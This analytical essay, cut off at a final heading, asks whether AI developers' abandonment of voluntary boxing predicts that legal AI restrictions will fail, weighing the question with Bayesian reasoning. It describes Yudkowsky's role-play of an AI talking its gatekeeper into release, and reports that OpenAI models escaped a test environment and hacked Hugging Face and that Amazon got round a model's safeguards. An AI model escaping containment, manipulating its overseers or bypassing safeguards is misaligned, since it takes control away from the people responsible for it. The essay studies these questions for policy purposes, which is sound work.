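# Does the failure of voluntary AI isolation predict the fate of AI restrictions enforced by law?

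## What AI isolation was and how developers abandoned it

AI isolation, usually called boxing, means running an AI system so that it can affect the world only through a few guarded channels, typically without internet access. Researchers proposed it in the early 2000s as a precaution for machines more intelligent than people. Developers would keep such a machine sealed off, watch how it behaved, and connect it only once they had good grounds to think it safe. No law required this, and from 2020 onwards the leading developers instead connected their systems to other companies' software, then to the web, and then to users' files and accounts.

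Observers disagree about what this implies for laws restricting AI. According to the usefulness argument, capable, connected AI is so valuable that no restriction on it will last, so laws will fail as isolation did. Others reply that each developer could drop isolation alone, whereas a law brings penalties, detection and coordination among competitors, so the failure of isolation is weak evidence that laws will fail.

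### The proposals of 2002 to 2016

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at a nonprofit called the Singularity Institute, described AI isolation in a dialogue he wrote in 2002. One speaker suggests confining an AI to sealed hardware that can communicate only with its original programmers, who would keep it there until they were convinced it was safe. The other answers that a mind that thinks faster and better than a human could talk the programmers into letting it out, however secure the hardware. The first speaker cannot imagine being persuaded, so the second proposes a role-play to find out.

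Yudkowsky ran that role-play twice in 2002. He played the AI, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who decides whether to let it out. They typed to each other in a private chat for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky owed the gatekeeper $10 in March and $20 in July if he failed to get out. He got out both times. He kept the conversations secret because, as he explained in a mailing-list message, *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), readers would otherwise tell themselves they would have resisted. The rules he wrote afterwards excluded bribes and verbal tricks. The gatekeeper had to make a real and voluntary decision to release the AI, and could refuse on any grounds as long as he kept talking. Two runs with secret transcripts establish very little, and Yudkowsky described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

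Yudkowsky's rules also gave one gatekeeper sole power to release the AI. He listed some variants for other people to try, including a committee that could free the AI only by acting in unison, but said he had no time to run them himself. The two games therefore tested a single gatekeeper, who is roughly in the position of a company deciding about its own product, and did not show how well shared control would work.

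In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described an ideal form of isolation that he called the leakproof singularity. ("Singularity" here means runaway growth in machine intelligence, as each generation of systems designs a more capable one.) Developers would build AI inside a simulated world whose laws prevented anything inside from affecting the outside. They could then study the system in many settings before giving it access to the real world. Chalmers thought a fully leakproof version impossible, or at least pointless, because anyone who observes the simulation takes information out of it and is affected by that information. A system that knew of its makers could also promise them benefits, such as cures for diseases, if they released it. Developers would therefore have to stop information from leaking in as well as out, so they could not converse with the system or give it human texts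 from which it could learn psychology. He concluded that such confinement would almost certainly not hold a superintelligence that wanted to leave, but was still worth using for early and weaker systems. If those turned out well, their makers could lower the barriers in stages.

By that standard, current AI was never isolated. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on enormous quantities of human writing, so the models were not sealed off from incoming information even before anyone connected them to anything.

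In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a looser arrangement, an "Oracle AI" that acts in the world only by answering questions. They found considerable difficulties in controlling even this narrow design. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, fitted the description fairly well for its first few months, though millions of people were using it.

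Papers on containment kept appearing until at least 2016, mostly about whether an isolated AI could escape. Whether developers would isolate it in the first place received less attention, partly because many people assumed they would. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online essay that Yudkowsky co-wrote, describes the standard objection of about fifteen years earlier, which was that nobody would be dumb enough to give an advanced AI much freedom and that its builders would surely put trained and suitably paranoid gatekeepers in front of it. (The essay argues that a fully isolated AI is safe but useless.) In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) similarly reconstructed the old consensus as a list of things not to do with powerful AI: teach it to code, connect it to the internet, give it a public programming interface, or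 start an arms race. Both accounts come from critics of the industry and were written after the precaution had lapsed, and whether developers ever adopted isolation as a norm is a separate question.

### How developers connected their systems

OpenAI took an early and large step away from isolation in June 2020, when it began to offer access to its language model GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which let outside developers' software send text to the model and get text back. The model still only produced text, but customers now decided what happened to that text and could pass it straight to a website, a database or another program without anyone reading it first. In his list, Tegmark warns against public APIs because malicious users can build the model into their own code.

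Web search came next. In February 2023 Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model and looked up current pages before answering. ChatGPT could not yet search the web. It had access only to its training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts new plugin feature for ChatGPT* (2023), and that data ended in 2021.

OpenAI removed the limit on 23 March 2023 with plugins, tools that let a language model fetch current information, run computations or use other companies' services. Twelve of the first plugins came from outside firms, including Expedia, Instacart, OpenTable, Shopify and Slack, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Browser, Plug-In and API Support for ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI added two of its own, a web browser and a code interpreter that runs programs the chatbot writes.

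TechCrunch reported that OpenAI admitted a chatbot with web access might send fraudulent emails, get round safety restrictions or make bad actors more capable, but said it had built in safeguards after internal and external testing. The code interpreter ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off area of a computer, behind a firewall. The researcher who posts as davidad (2023) pointed out the next day that isolating the code tool achieved little. OpenAI had cut it off from the internet so that generated code would have no direct effect on the world, davidad noted, but the same launch connected ChatGPT to Zapier, a service that links apps to one another. Through Zapier, ChatGPT could carry out more than 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps.

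OpenAI explained its reasons in the launch announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023). It wrote that users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT came out. In a passage that CMSWire quoted, it added that plugins could take "safe, constrained actions" at a user's explicit request, making the whole system more useful. It also said that, for safety, it was releasing the tools gradually so that it could study their use, impact and alignment problems in the real world. Chalmers had put study inside the box first and access afterwards. Under OpenAI's approach, which it calls iterative deployment, the company studies its systems partly by giving them access.

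After plugins, developers built agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and choose their own actions. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser by clicking and typing. In February Anthropic, a rival developer, released Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In July OpenAI released a ChatGPT agent that combined a browser, a tool for running code and access to a user's accounts, such as email. Meanwhile, larger companies were adding AI to products people already owned and letting it see their email, photos and calendars. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* gives Microsoft and Apple as examples, and adds that smaller firms tend to connect each new model to every tool they can find. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that by July 2026 governments too were increasingly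 giving agents access to sensitive military and intelligence systems.

Companies ended isolation step by step. Each step opened one more channel, and a company could take it on its own authority. Companies made the releases described here because customers wanted connected systems and the companies wanted to sell them. The danger in the 2002 role-play was that the machine would persuade its keeper, but none of these releases required that.

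### Where isolation survives

Developers still use isolation during training and testing. They do not give models internet access during training, according to *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, although the computers that do the training are online, mostly in rented cloud facilities. They also test models in closed environments, some of which failed to contain the models in several incidents disclosed in July 2026. Kahn and Forlini report that in the most prominent incident, OpenAI models escaped a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July.

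OpenAI launched plugins because it saw a benefit in opening a channel, but in the July test it meant to keep the channel shut and could not. The usefulness argument draws on cases like plugins, where people stop wanting the restriction. A leak like the one in July is an engineering and security problem, and it could defeat a restriction that everyone involved still supports, including a legal one.

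For the most part, no law required developers to isolate their models. Peter Wallich, a policy expert who used to work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most existing AI regulation does not cover what developers do with their models internally. Each company still largely decided for itself how strictly to isolate a model during testing.

### Three kinds of restraint

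A *unilateral default* is a precaution that each developer adopts or drops on its own, with no agreement binding it and no penalty for dropping it. Isolation was a unilateral default from GPT-3 to the agents of 2025. OpenAI needed nobody's consent to launch plugins, and it had no agreement with Google or Microsoft to keep its chatbot offline.

A *nonbinding commitment* is a public promise, made jointly by several developers or by one developer to a government, that no court or regulator can enforce. In early June 2026, for example, President Trump issued an executive order that invited AI developers to let the US government test their models 30 days before release. The order stated that it should not be read as creating a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement. A developer that publicly accepts such an invitation makes a nonbinding commitment. If it later breaks that commitment, it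 may lose goodwill in Washington, but it faces no fine.

A *binding rule* is a legal duty or prohibition that a public authority or court can enforce with penalties or orders. The same government imposed such a rule within days. Kahn and Forlini describe how it placed temporary export controls on Anthropic's Mythos model and on Fable, the public version with guardrails. It did so after Amazon found a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, including its own employees. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, once Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards and agreed to help build a shared scale for grading such workarounds. This was one short episode, so it supports only limited conclusions. Still, two commercially valuable models went offline because of a government order, and nothing similar happened in the history of AI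 isolation.

A restraint can also move from one of these categories to another. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for the most advanced AI. Participation would be voluntary at first and become mandatory once the body's safety assessments had proved reliable.

Tegmark blamed the collapse of the old precautions on a race that made it hard for well-meaning company leaders to resist commercial and geopolitical pressure, and concluded: "No player can pause alone." His argument can support either the view that a binding rule would fail as the voluntary precautions did or the view that it could succeed. If the pressure matters most, there is little reason to expect it to spare the legislators who write the rules and the officials who enforce them. But if the main problem was that each player was acting alone, a rule that binds them all at once removes much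 of the reason for breaking it.

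## The argument that usefulness defeats every restriction

People who expect AI laws to fail as isolation did mostly reason from money and competition. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A restriction lowers what an AI system can do for its owner.
2. The loss grows as AI systems improve.
3. A developer that accepts the loss will lose customers and investors to one that does not.
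4. Developers, users or governments will therefore drop, evade or repeal the restriction.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), present much of this case against isolation in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* they imagine burying an AI's computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. Such an AI would harm no one, but it would not cure cancer either, so its builders have to open a channel. Suppose the only channel is one person, Alice, who follows the AI's instructions for building a new technology. If the AI is far more capable than she is, she will do many things she does not understand, and the AI can in effect act in the world through her. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that isolation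 stops being safe as soon as anyone uses the system. They add that an AI with access to email and the web earns more, and that a company that tightly constrained its AI would leave control of the future to "a more reckless actor".

The claim that restrictions make AI less useful is strongest for isolation, because owners want AI to affect the world and isolation limits exactly that. Many legal restrictions limit something else. Testing a model before release, for example, takes time and money, but the finished product keeps all its connections. Even a severe law could leave existing products alone. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a ban on further research into advanced AI that would still let people use ChatGPT. They argue that society is mostly not clamouring for the improvements such a ban would prevent. Investors may feel differently, since roughly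 40% of the stock market is tied to hopes for AI, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026).

It also seems right that the loss grows as systems improve. Taking web access away from a chatbot that writes poems removes little of its value, while doing the same to an agent that does a week of office work removes most of it. But the dangers grow too, which can increase support for restrictions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. By September 2026 he wanted to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had alarmed him. In July, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading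 AI companies, including Amodei, had asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary.

The claim about customers and investors fits a precaution that one company takes alone much better than one that all its rivals must also take, because a cautious company loses business only if a less cautious rival can take it. Amodei's proposals reflect this distinction. He committed Anthropic, on its own, to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, but said that limits on the pace of progress would need coordination across the industry. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he called regulation the most effective method because it also covers companies that will not cooperate voluntarily.

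Caution can even help a company that acts alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals took more interest in the practice once candidates told them this. He also says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead. These are a chief executive's claims about his own company, and outsiders cannot easily check them. Still, Anthropic did not fall behind. Karpf, who is highly critical of Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), described the company there as currently winning the AI race.

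Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not necessarily follow. The premises establish that someone would profit from removing a restriction, but not that this profit outweighs whatever weighs against removing it. A law can also change the profit. As Karpf points out, regulations shape market incentives by rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others. A connected AI system is worth less to its owner if it brings a large fine or cannot legally be sold.

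### Four ways a restriction can fail

Usefulness can defeat a restriction in four ways. The developer may openly abandon it, or claim to comply while secretly breaking it. Users may switch to a rival that the restriction does not cover. Voters and lobbyists may persuade a government to weaken, delay or repeal it.

Companies ended voluntary isolation by choosing to drop it. When OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to browse the web, it said so publicly. It had no reason to hide the decision, since nobody could punish it, and no reason to lobby, since there was no law to repeal. Microsoft's Bing chatbot could already search the web, which gave OpenAI a competitive reason to change its policy. But customers who switched to Bing did not change what ChatGPT could access, and it stayed offline until OpenAI connected it.

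A company can drop a voluntary restriction openly and without penalty, but if it openly breaks a law, it has to pay the penalty. To avoid that, it must hide the breach, get the law changed, or comply and risk losing customers to suppliers outside the law's reach. All of these are harder than dropping a voluntary restriction. An employee or inspector may expose a secret breach. Lobbying takes time and can fail. Customers will leave only if someone elsewhere offers a product nearly as good.

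A law could still fail by several routes at once. For example, if customers start leaving for foreign suppliers, companies can cite the lost business when they lobby for repeal. Anyone predicting that AI laws will fail therefore needs evidence about secrecy, foreign competition or politics. The history of voluntary isolation contains little such evidence, because developers never had to use those routes.

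### Why Yudkowsky and Soares still want a treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers were never going to keep AI isolated, yet they call for an international treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The two positions are consistent. They predict that people will build AI deeply into the economy because it makes money, but only "absent a radical change of course", and a treaty would be such a change. Their warning about the cautious company applies to one that holds back while others carry on.

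*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* also denies that superintelligence would be useful to whoever built it. It argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current knowledge would kill everyone, including its makers, so a government that understood this would gain nothing by breaking the treaty. It concedes that a leader might take the gamble if he thought it carried a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of extinction. For such cases it calls for monitoring, enforcement and, as a last resort, military force. It cites as a precedent the limited US strike in June 2025 to disrupt Iran's ability to make nuclear weapons.

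MIRI has drafted an agreement along these lines. According to MIRI's *Summary*, it has fifteen articles, and the first follows the opening article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The draft would require monitoring of training runs that use more than 10²² floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and make runs above 10²⁴ illegal.

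The treaty could serve its purpose even if every restriction eventually fails, because it would not have to last forever. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a monitoring regime cannot last forever and that humanity will need some other way out. They think eighty years, roughly the time since the first atomic bomb, might be enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, likewise aims to stop development that comes too early.

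Their position is therefore coherent, but it may not be realistic. It relies heavily on leaders coming to believe that superintelligence would kill them, and many informed people do not believe this. Amodei, for example, thinks that AI can be built safely and that the benefits would be enormous. A government that agrees with him still has a strong reason to race to build it, so the usefulness argument fully applies to that government.

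### Whether money defeats national laws

After the Hugging Face attack, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier wrote *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, an essay for Foreign Policy that he reposted on his blog on 3 August 2026. In it, he calls all the main proposals for controlling AI futile. These include limiting models to selected users, export controls on models and chips, mandatory kill switches, and a pause in research. He argues that most apply in only one country, most do not affect models that people run on their own machines, and all ignore how fast AI is advancing worldwide.

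He has good examples of capabilities appearing outside the companies that restrict their models. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities, but a Czech company, Aisle, reproduced those results with a smaller, cheaper model and more sophisticated software around it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model, Kimi K3, that anyone can download and run without guardrails. When Hugging Face came under attack, it could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to analyse the attack, because both companies limit their models' cybersecurity functions. The American restrictions stayed in place, but Hugging Face got around them by using a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

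Schneier offers much less support for the claim that money will defeat regulation inside the United States. He writes in a single sentence that even national regulation "will be neutered by the massive amounts of money" in AI companies, and gives no example. Amodei provides some support in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he says that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year and that American policymakers had largely rejected even chip export controls and modest regulation. He calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very difficult to restrain at all. Voters also have money at stake, since a third of American wealth is in shares, according to Axios.

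But Schneier himself complains that American companies restrict their most capable models because they fear the government will otherwise ban them. If money had already made national regulation harmless, they would have little to fear. The export controls of June 2026, which took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable offline, suggest that the fear was reasonable. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites an argument by one of its editors, Alan Rozenshtein, that export controls already work as a de facto kill switch for the most advanced models. Two weeks of controls don't show whether a government could hold out against a rich industry for years, but they are evidence against the idea that money makes a national government powerless.

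Schneier's argument is therefore stronger about users going elsewhere than about politics, and it is strongest when applied to restrictions meant to keep a capability out of everyone's hands. If an attacker can download a similar model from abroad, blocking the American one achieves little. But a law requiring American developers to secure their own test environments can reduce accidents at those companies regardless of what people download from China.

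### The strong claim and the weak claim

People often use the same name for two claims about restrictions on useful technologies. The strong claim is that every such restriction eventually fails. The weak claim is that every such restriction faces pressure from people who would profit without it.

In *The Futility of Prohibition*, the writer Kevin Kelly defends something close to the strong claim. He looked for large-scale bans on technologies over the past thousand years and found about 40. A few lasted a long time, such as Japan's ban on guns (a century) and China's on exploration ships (three centuries). But he found that most did not last much longer than the normal life of a technology, and that bans have been getting shorter. He concludes that a ban only postpones a technology. However, his chart of how long bans lasted includes only those that had ended. A ban that began twenty years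 before he drew the chart could appear on it only if it had lasted less than twenty years, so the recent bans on the chart were certain to look short.

A single durable restriction on a useful technology is enough to refute the strong claim that usefulness defeats every restriction. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of uranium enrichment, which private companies may not carry out without government oversight, however useful cheap nuclear energy would be. In *The OpenAI Shock*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby mentions air-traffic control, which pilots accepted for safety although they had loved flying wherever they pleased. Aircraft are clearly useful, and the restrictions on them have lasted for generations. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, where opposition from scientists and activists has prevented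 even research. That example is weaker because nobody yet knows how useful geoengineering would be.

None of these cases is evidence against the weak claim. A company could still make money by enriching uranium without supervision, which is one reason governments keep supervising it.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, defend a narrower version of the strong claim. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They argue that societies could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas were adequate substitutes, and could forgo human cloning because its benefits would take decades or longer to arrive. In their view, efforts to stop a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They cite Britain's ban on exporting industrial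 machinery in the early nineteenth century, which smugglers defeated, and the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. But they concede that governments may be able to delay such a technology or regulate its use. Most AI laws attempt no more than that, so even if the narrower claim is true, it does not predict that those laws will fail.

Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, objects in *Technocalvinism* that nothing could disprove the narrower claim, because its defenders can say of any technology people hold back that its advantages were not decisive. The objection is fair when defenders judge those advantages after they know the outcome. Researchers could test the claim by rating each technology's advantages before checking whether restrictions on it lasted.

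Nuclear weapons are the hardest case, and both sides cite them. Barnett and colleagues stress that many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread, while Yudkowsky and Soares stress that eighty years have passed without a large nuclear war. Both are right, so whether the restrictions worked depends on what they were meant to prevent. The same is true of AI restrictions. A rule requiring safety tests achieves most of its purpose if most large developers obey it, but a ban on superintelligence fails completely, in Yudkowsky and Soares's view, if a single developer builds one.

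Schneier's advice to give up on control and turn to defence depends on the strong claim or something very close to it. So does the assertion by Barnett and colleagues that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. If some restrictions last, anyone who wants to dismiss a particular AI law has to explain why that law will not last.

The weak claim supports the more modest advice that governments should expect lobbying, pay for enforcement, and not count on one company to take an expensive precaution alone. Amodei's position requires no more than this. He still considers a complete stop infeasible, but in November 2026 he outlined binding legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

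Anyone who accepts the weak claim also has a reason to design rules that are easy to check. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Other countries could detect atmospheric tests from a distance but not underground tests, which the treaty did not ban.

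## How much evidence the abandonment of isolation provides

People who expect AI laws to fail often cite the failure of voluntary isolation as their main example. An example supports a claim only if it would have been less likely had the claim been false. If usefulness could defeat voluntary precautions but not enforced laws, developers would still very probably have connected their systems. Their doing so is therefore weak evidence that usefulness defeats every restriction. Some people go further and say it is no evidence at all, because developers never adopted isolation in the first place.

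### Whether developers ever adopted isolation

A commenter raised this objection on Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* (2023), a blog post about the launch of ChatGPT plugins. In the commenter's account, Yudkowsky warned that AI would kill everyone, optimists about technology proposed putting it in a box, and Yudkowsky convinced them that the box would not hold. So by the 2020s the optimists had decided not to bother with a box, which dismayed the people who worked on AI safety. The commenter thought it strange to complain about "something not happening when no one ever said 'this needs to happen.'"

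Another reader in the same discussion had proposed a form of isolation the year before. Developers would train a general AI on data with no information about humans or computers, test it in a sandbox, and sell products such as art and games after checking them for hidden dangers. People working on AI safety replied that this might gain a little time but would not work for the most capable systems. This is one person's recollection, but the scepticism was common. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing*, a reference page on a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, long-term confinement of a general AI is not regarded as likely to work.

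If the objection is right, nobody broke a promise when OpenAI launched plugins. The people who had expected isolation were mostly outsiders forecasting what sensible developers would do. The failure of their forecast shows that they misjudged developers, but it is much weaker evidence of what happens to a policy that a company has adopted, announced and built its work around.

The objection goes a little too far. A person can doubt that a box will hold forever and still want one for now, as Chalmers did for early systems. Isolation also had some expert support by 2023. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks) should do. Of the 51 who replied, about half worked at such companies. One of the survey's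 50 statements was that these companies should contain models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, for example by boxing them or air-gapping (keeping a computer physically disconnected from any network). Some 80% of respondents agreed, 53% of them strongly, and 6% disagreed.

That was slightly less support than the average statement received, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that the statements' abstract wording made agreement easier. The survey also began a month after the plugin launch. Most importantly, the statement covered only models that were already dangerous enough, so someone could agree with it without objecting to connecting the ChatGPT of 2023 to the internet.

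OpenAI's researchers had taken a similar view. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web. The model had live web access even during training, an exception to the practice that Yudkowsky and Soares later described. The researchers judged the risk very low, but wrote that as models became more capable, developers should have to meet a higher burden of proof before giving them web access. They treated isolation as a precaution for later systems, and the paper did not commit OpenAI to starting it at any particular point.

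A defender of the usefulness argument can reply that the lack of demand for isolation is itself evidence. If isolation had required little sacrifice, more people would have asked for it, and perhaps nobody did because everyone could see that companies would refuse. Another commenter on Mowshowitz's post made a similar point, that AI companies would probably have resisted isolation because they wanted the most capable systems they could get.

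Whether silence counts as evidence depends on how likely people were to speak up otherwise. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a guide from a British centre for research on higher education, uses the example of feeling for change in a pocket. Finding none is strong evidence that there is none, because a hand would normally find a coin. The silence about isolation is much less informative, since it has at least two other explanations. Many safety advocates thought that a box could not hold a superintelligence, and many other people assumed that developers would build a box without being asked. Neither group had to think isolation expensive to stay silent. The reply therefore has some force, but it supports only the claim that isolation was unattractive to companies and leaves open what they would have done if a law had required it.

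### An illustrative calculation

Political scientists use the term *process tracing* for explaining a single case by comparing rival explanations with the evidence. Fairfield and Charman, in *Formal Bayesian process tracing*, discuss how to do this with Bayesian probability, in which a person starts with some degree of belief in each hypothesis and adjusts it according to how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence. The same method works here with two hypotheses:

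- H1: usefulness defeats any restriction, enforced or not.
- H2: usefulness defeats only restraints that a developer can drop alone.

All the numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities. Suppose the chance that developers would abandon isolation was 0.95 if H1 is true and 0.90 if H2 is true. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours H1, is 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who began with a 30% belief in H1 and a 70% belief in H2 should now believe H1 to this degree:

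(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.285 ÷ 0.915 ≈ 31%

The abandonment of isolation raises the belief by about one percentage point.

Other reasonable numbers give a similar answer. If abandonment was certain under H1 and had a 0.70 chance under H2, the belief in H1 would rise from 30% to 38%. It would rise much more only if abandonment was improbable under H2. But H2 includes the claim that AI's usefulness leads developers to abandon restraints they can drop alone. Isolation was such a restraint, so anyone who thinks developers would probably have kept it is rejecting H2.

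Suppose instead that a large developer openly defied a rule that a government was enforcing, and that this event had a probability of 0.8 under H1 and 0.2 under H2. The likelihood ratio would be 4, and the same person's belief in H1 would rise from 30% to about 63%. Defiance would be much stronger evidence than the abandonment of isolation because the two hypotheses make different predictions about enforced rules but the same predictions about voluntary ones.

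The abandonment of isolation is weak evidence, the kind that a "straw in the wind" test provides in process tracing. Bennett (2014) explains in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* that the result of such a test may be suggestive but is far from definitive.

### What the episode shows about commercial pressure

The episode is more informative about a third hypothesis, H3, that the commercial pressure on AI companies is weak. If H3 were true, developers would probably have kept isolation even without a law. Suppose the chance of abandonment under H3 was only 0.20, and someone initially gave H3 a 20% probability and divided the other 80% between H1 and H2 in the same proportions as before.

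| Hypothesis | Belief before | Chance of abandonment | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: usefulness defeats any restriction | 24% | 0.95 | 30% |
| H2: usefulness defeats only restraints a developer can drop alone | 56% | 0.90 | 65% |
| H3: commercial pressure is weak | 20% | 0.20 | 5% |

The probability of weak pressure falls by three-quarters. H1 rises by about six percentage points and H2 by nine, which leaves H2 still more than twice as probable as H1.

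Some people should therefore have become noticeably more pessimistic about AI laws after watching developers connect their systems. Suppose someone had been 60% confident that commercial pressure was weak and had given H1 only 12%. With the same chances of abandonment, their belief in H1 should rise to 23%, because they had underestimated the pressure that any law would have to withstand. Someone who already knew that the pressure was strong would learn almost nothing about laws.

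There is also direct evidence of the pressure, beyond the plugin requests that OpenAI reported. Mowshowitz, who was scathing about the safety of plugins, wrote that ChatGPT's lack of current information often destroyed most or all of its value. He was already using connected rivals, Perplexity and Google's Bard, for many practical purposes, so it isn't surprising that OpenAI wanted to offer a connected product too.

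### Why the inference is weaker than the number of cases suggests

Many companies connected many systems between 2020 and 2025, but counting each one as a separate failure of isolation would overstate the evidence. If ten cases were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.06, together they would raise a 30% belief in H1 to about 43%.

But the cases were far from independent. The companies sold similar products to similar customers, and each watched what the others released. Some of the systems also shared parts. Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, and ChatGPT's web browser used Microsoft's Bing search service to find pages, as WebGPT had before it. Once one company had connected its chatbot, its rivals had a stronger reason to connect theirs, and this would have been true under both H1 and H2. When ten companies make the same choice for the same reason, and partly because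 of one another, they provide closer to one case's worth of evidence than ten.

Early systems also seemed harmless, so isolation appeared to offer little protection. WebGPT could interact with the internet only by sending queries to a search engine and following existing links, so it could not fill in a form or edit a page. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that a sufficiently capable system might get round these limits, but they thought WebGPT was far from capable enough.

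OpenAI kept some limits when it launched plugins in 2023. ChatGPT's browser could fetch web pages but not submit information to them, and OpenAI called the code interpreter's lack of internet access "the right initial tradeoff". Mowshowitz doubted that the limit on the browser would last. He also pointed out that outside programmers could already connect GPT-4 to almost anything through the API, although plugins made this much easier and OpenAI had trained the model to use them. On this view, keeping ChatGPT itself offline would have lost OpenAI a good deal of business and prevented little.

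People give up a precaution more readily when they see little danger, even if commercial pressure is modest. The calculation for H3 should allow for this. If the chance of abandonment under weak pressure was 0.50 instead of 0.20, belief in H3 falls only from 20% to 12%. Harmlessness and commercial pressure may both have contributed to the abandonment. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) reports the political scientist Sherry Zaks's point that when two causes work independently to produce an outcome, confirming one does not test the other.

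The apparent harmlessness of AI systems explains the early steps away from isolation better than the later ones. By January 2025 models were far more capable, and OpenAI's Operator could type into web pages, so it lacked the limit that Mowshowitz had doubted would last. Developers kept opening channels as their systems became stronger, which is hard to explain if they gave up isolation only because the systems were weak. Commercial pressure is the obvious explanation. Still, laws against dangerous AI would mostly apply to systems that many people already fear. A legislature that fears a system has a reason to keep it restricted, and OpenAI's researchers did not see such a reason in 2021.

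### Observations that would separate the hypotheses

To tell H1 from H2, an observer has to see whether companies obey rules that a public authority enforces and that cost them a significant amount of money. Companies would probably obey a cheap rule under both hypotheses, since it would make AI only slightly less useful. If companies broke more of their voluntary promises, that would also provide little evidence, for the same reason that the loss of isolation does.

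These observations would favour H1, the hypothesis that usefulness defeats enforced rules too:

- A large developer openly breaks a costly rule and carries on despite the authority's attempts to stop it.
- Regulators know of serious breaches and do nothing, or they impose fines that companies pay without changing what they do.
- Legislators in one country after another repeal or empty out a rule once it begins to cost companies money. A single repeal would be weaker evidence, because the rule may simply have been a bad one.
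- Customers get the forbidden capability from suppliers outside the law's reach, so that people use it about as much as before.

These would favour H2, the hypothesis that enforcement makes the difference:

- Several competing companies withhold a profitable product or feature for years because a law requires it.
- A rule survives a change of government and a determined lobbying campaign, and companies continue to obey it as the cost of obeying grows.
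- A company drops a precaution in countries where it is voluntary and keeps the same precaution where the law requires it.

Open defiance would be the most dramatic of these, but its absence would prove little. Process tracers would call such defiance a "smoking gun". BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, explains that finding such evidence strongly supports an explanation, while failing to find it weakens the explanation without eliminating it. The probability of 0.8 used earlier for defiance under H1 was probably too high, since companies usually have quieter ways to escape a law. If the true figures are 0.20 under H1 and 0.05 under H2, defiance would still raise a 30% belief in H1 to 63%, because the ratio is still 4. The absence of defiance would lower that belief only to about 27%. A few years without open defiance would therefore be weak evidence that AI laws work,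 unless someone had also checked for secret breaches and watched what happened to the laws themselves.

Short episodes have a similar weakness. Anthropic's compliance with the export controls of June 2026 is somewhat more probable under H2, but a company might accept a two-week loss even if it would fight hard against one lasting two years.

The cleanest test would be a company that treats the same precaution differently in different countries. Its product and competitors would be largely the same in each country, so the commercial pressure would be similar and the law would be the main difference. The history of isolation includes no such comparison, because no country required isolation when developers gave it up.

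## The unilateralist's curse and what a collective decision changes

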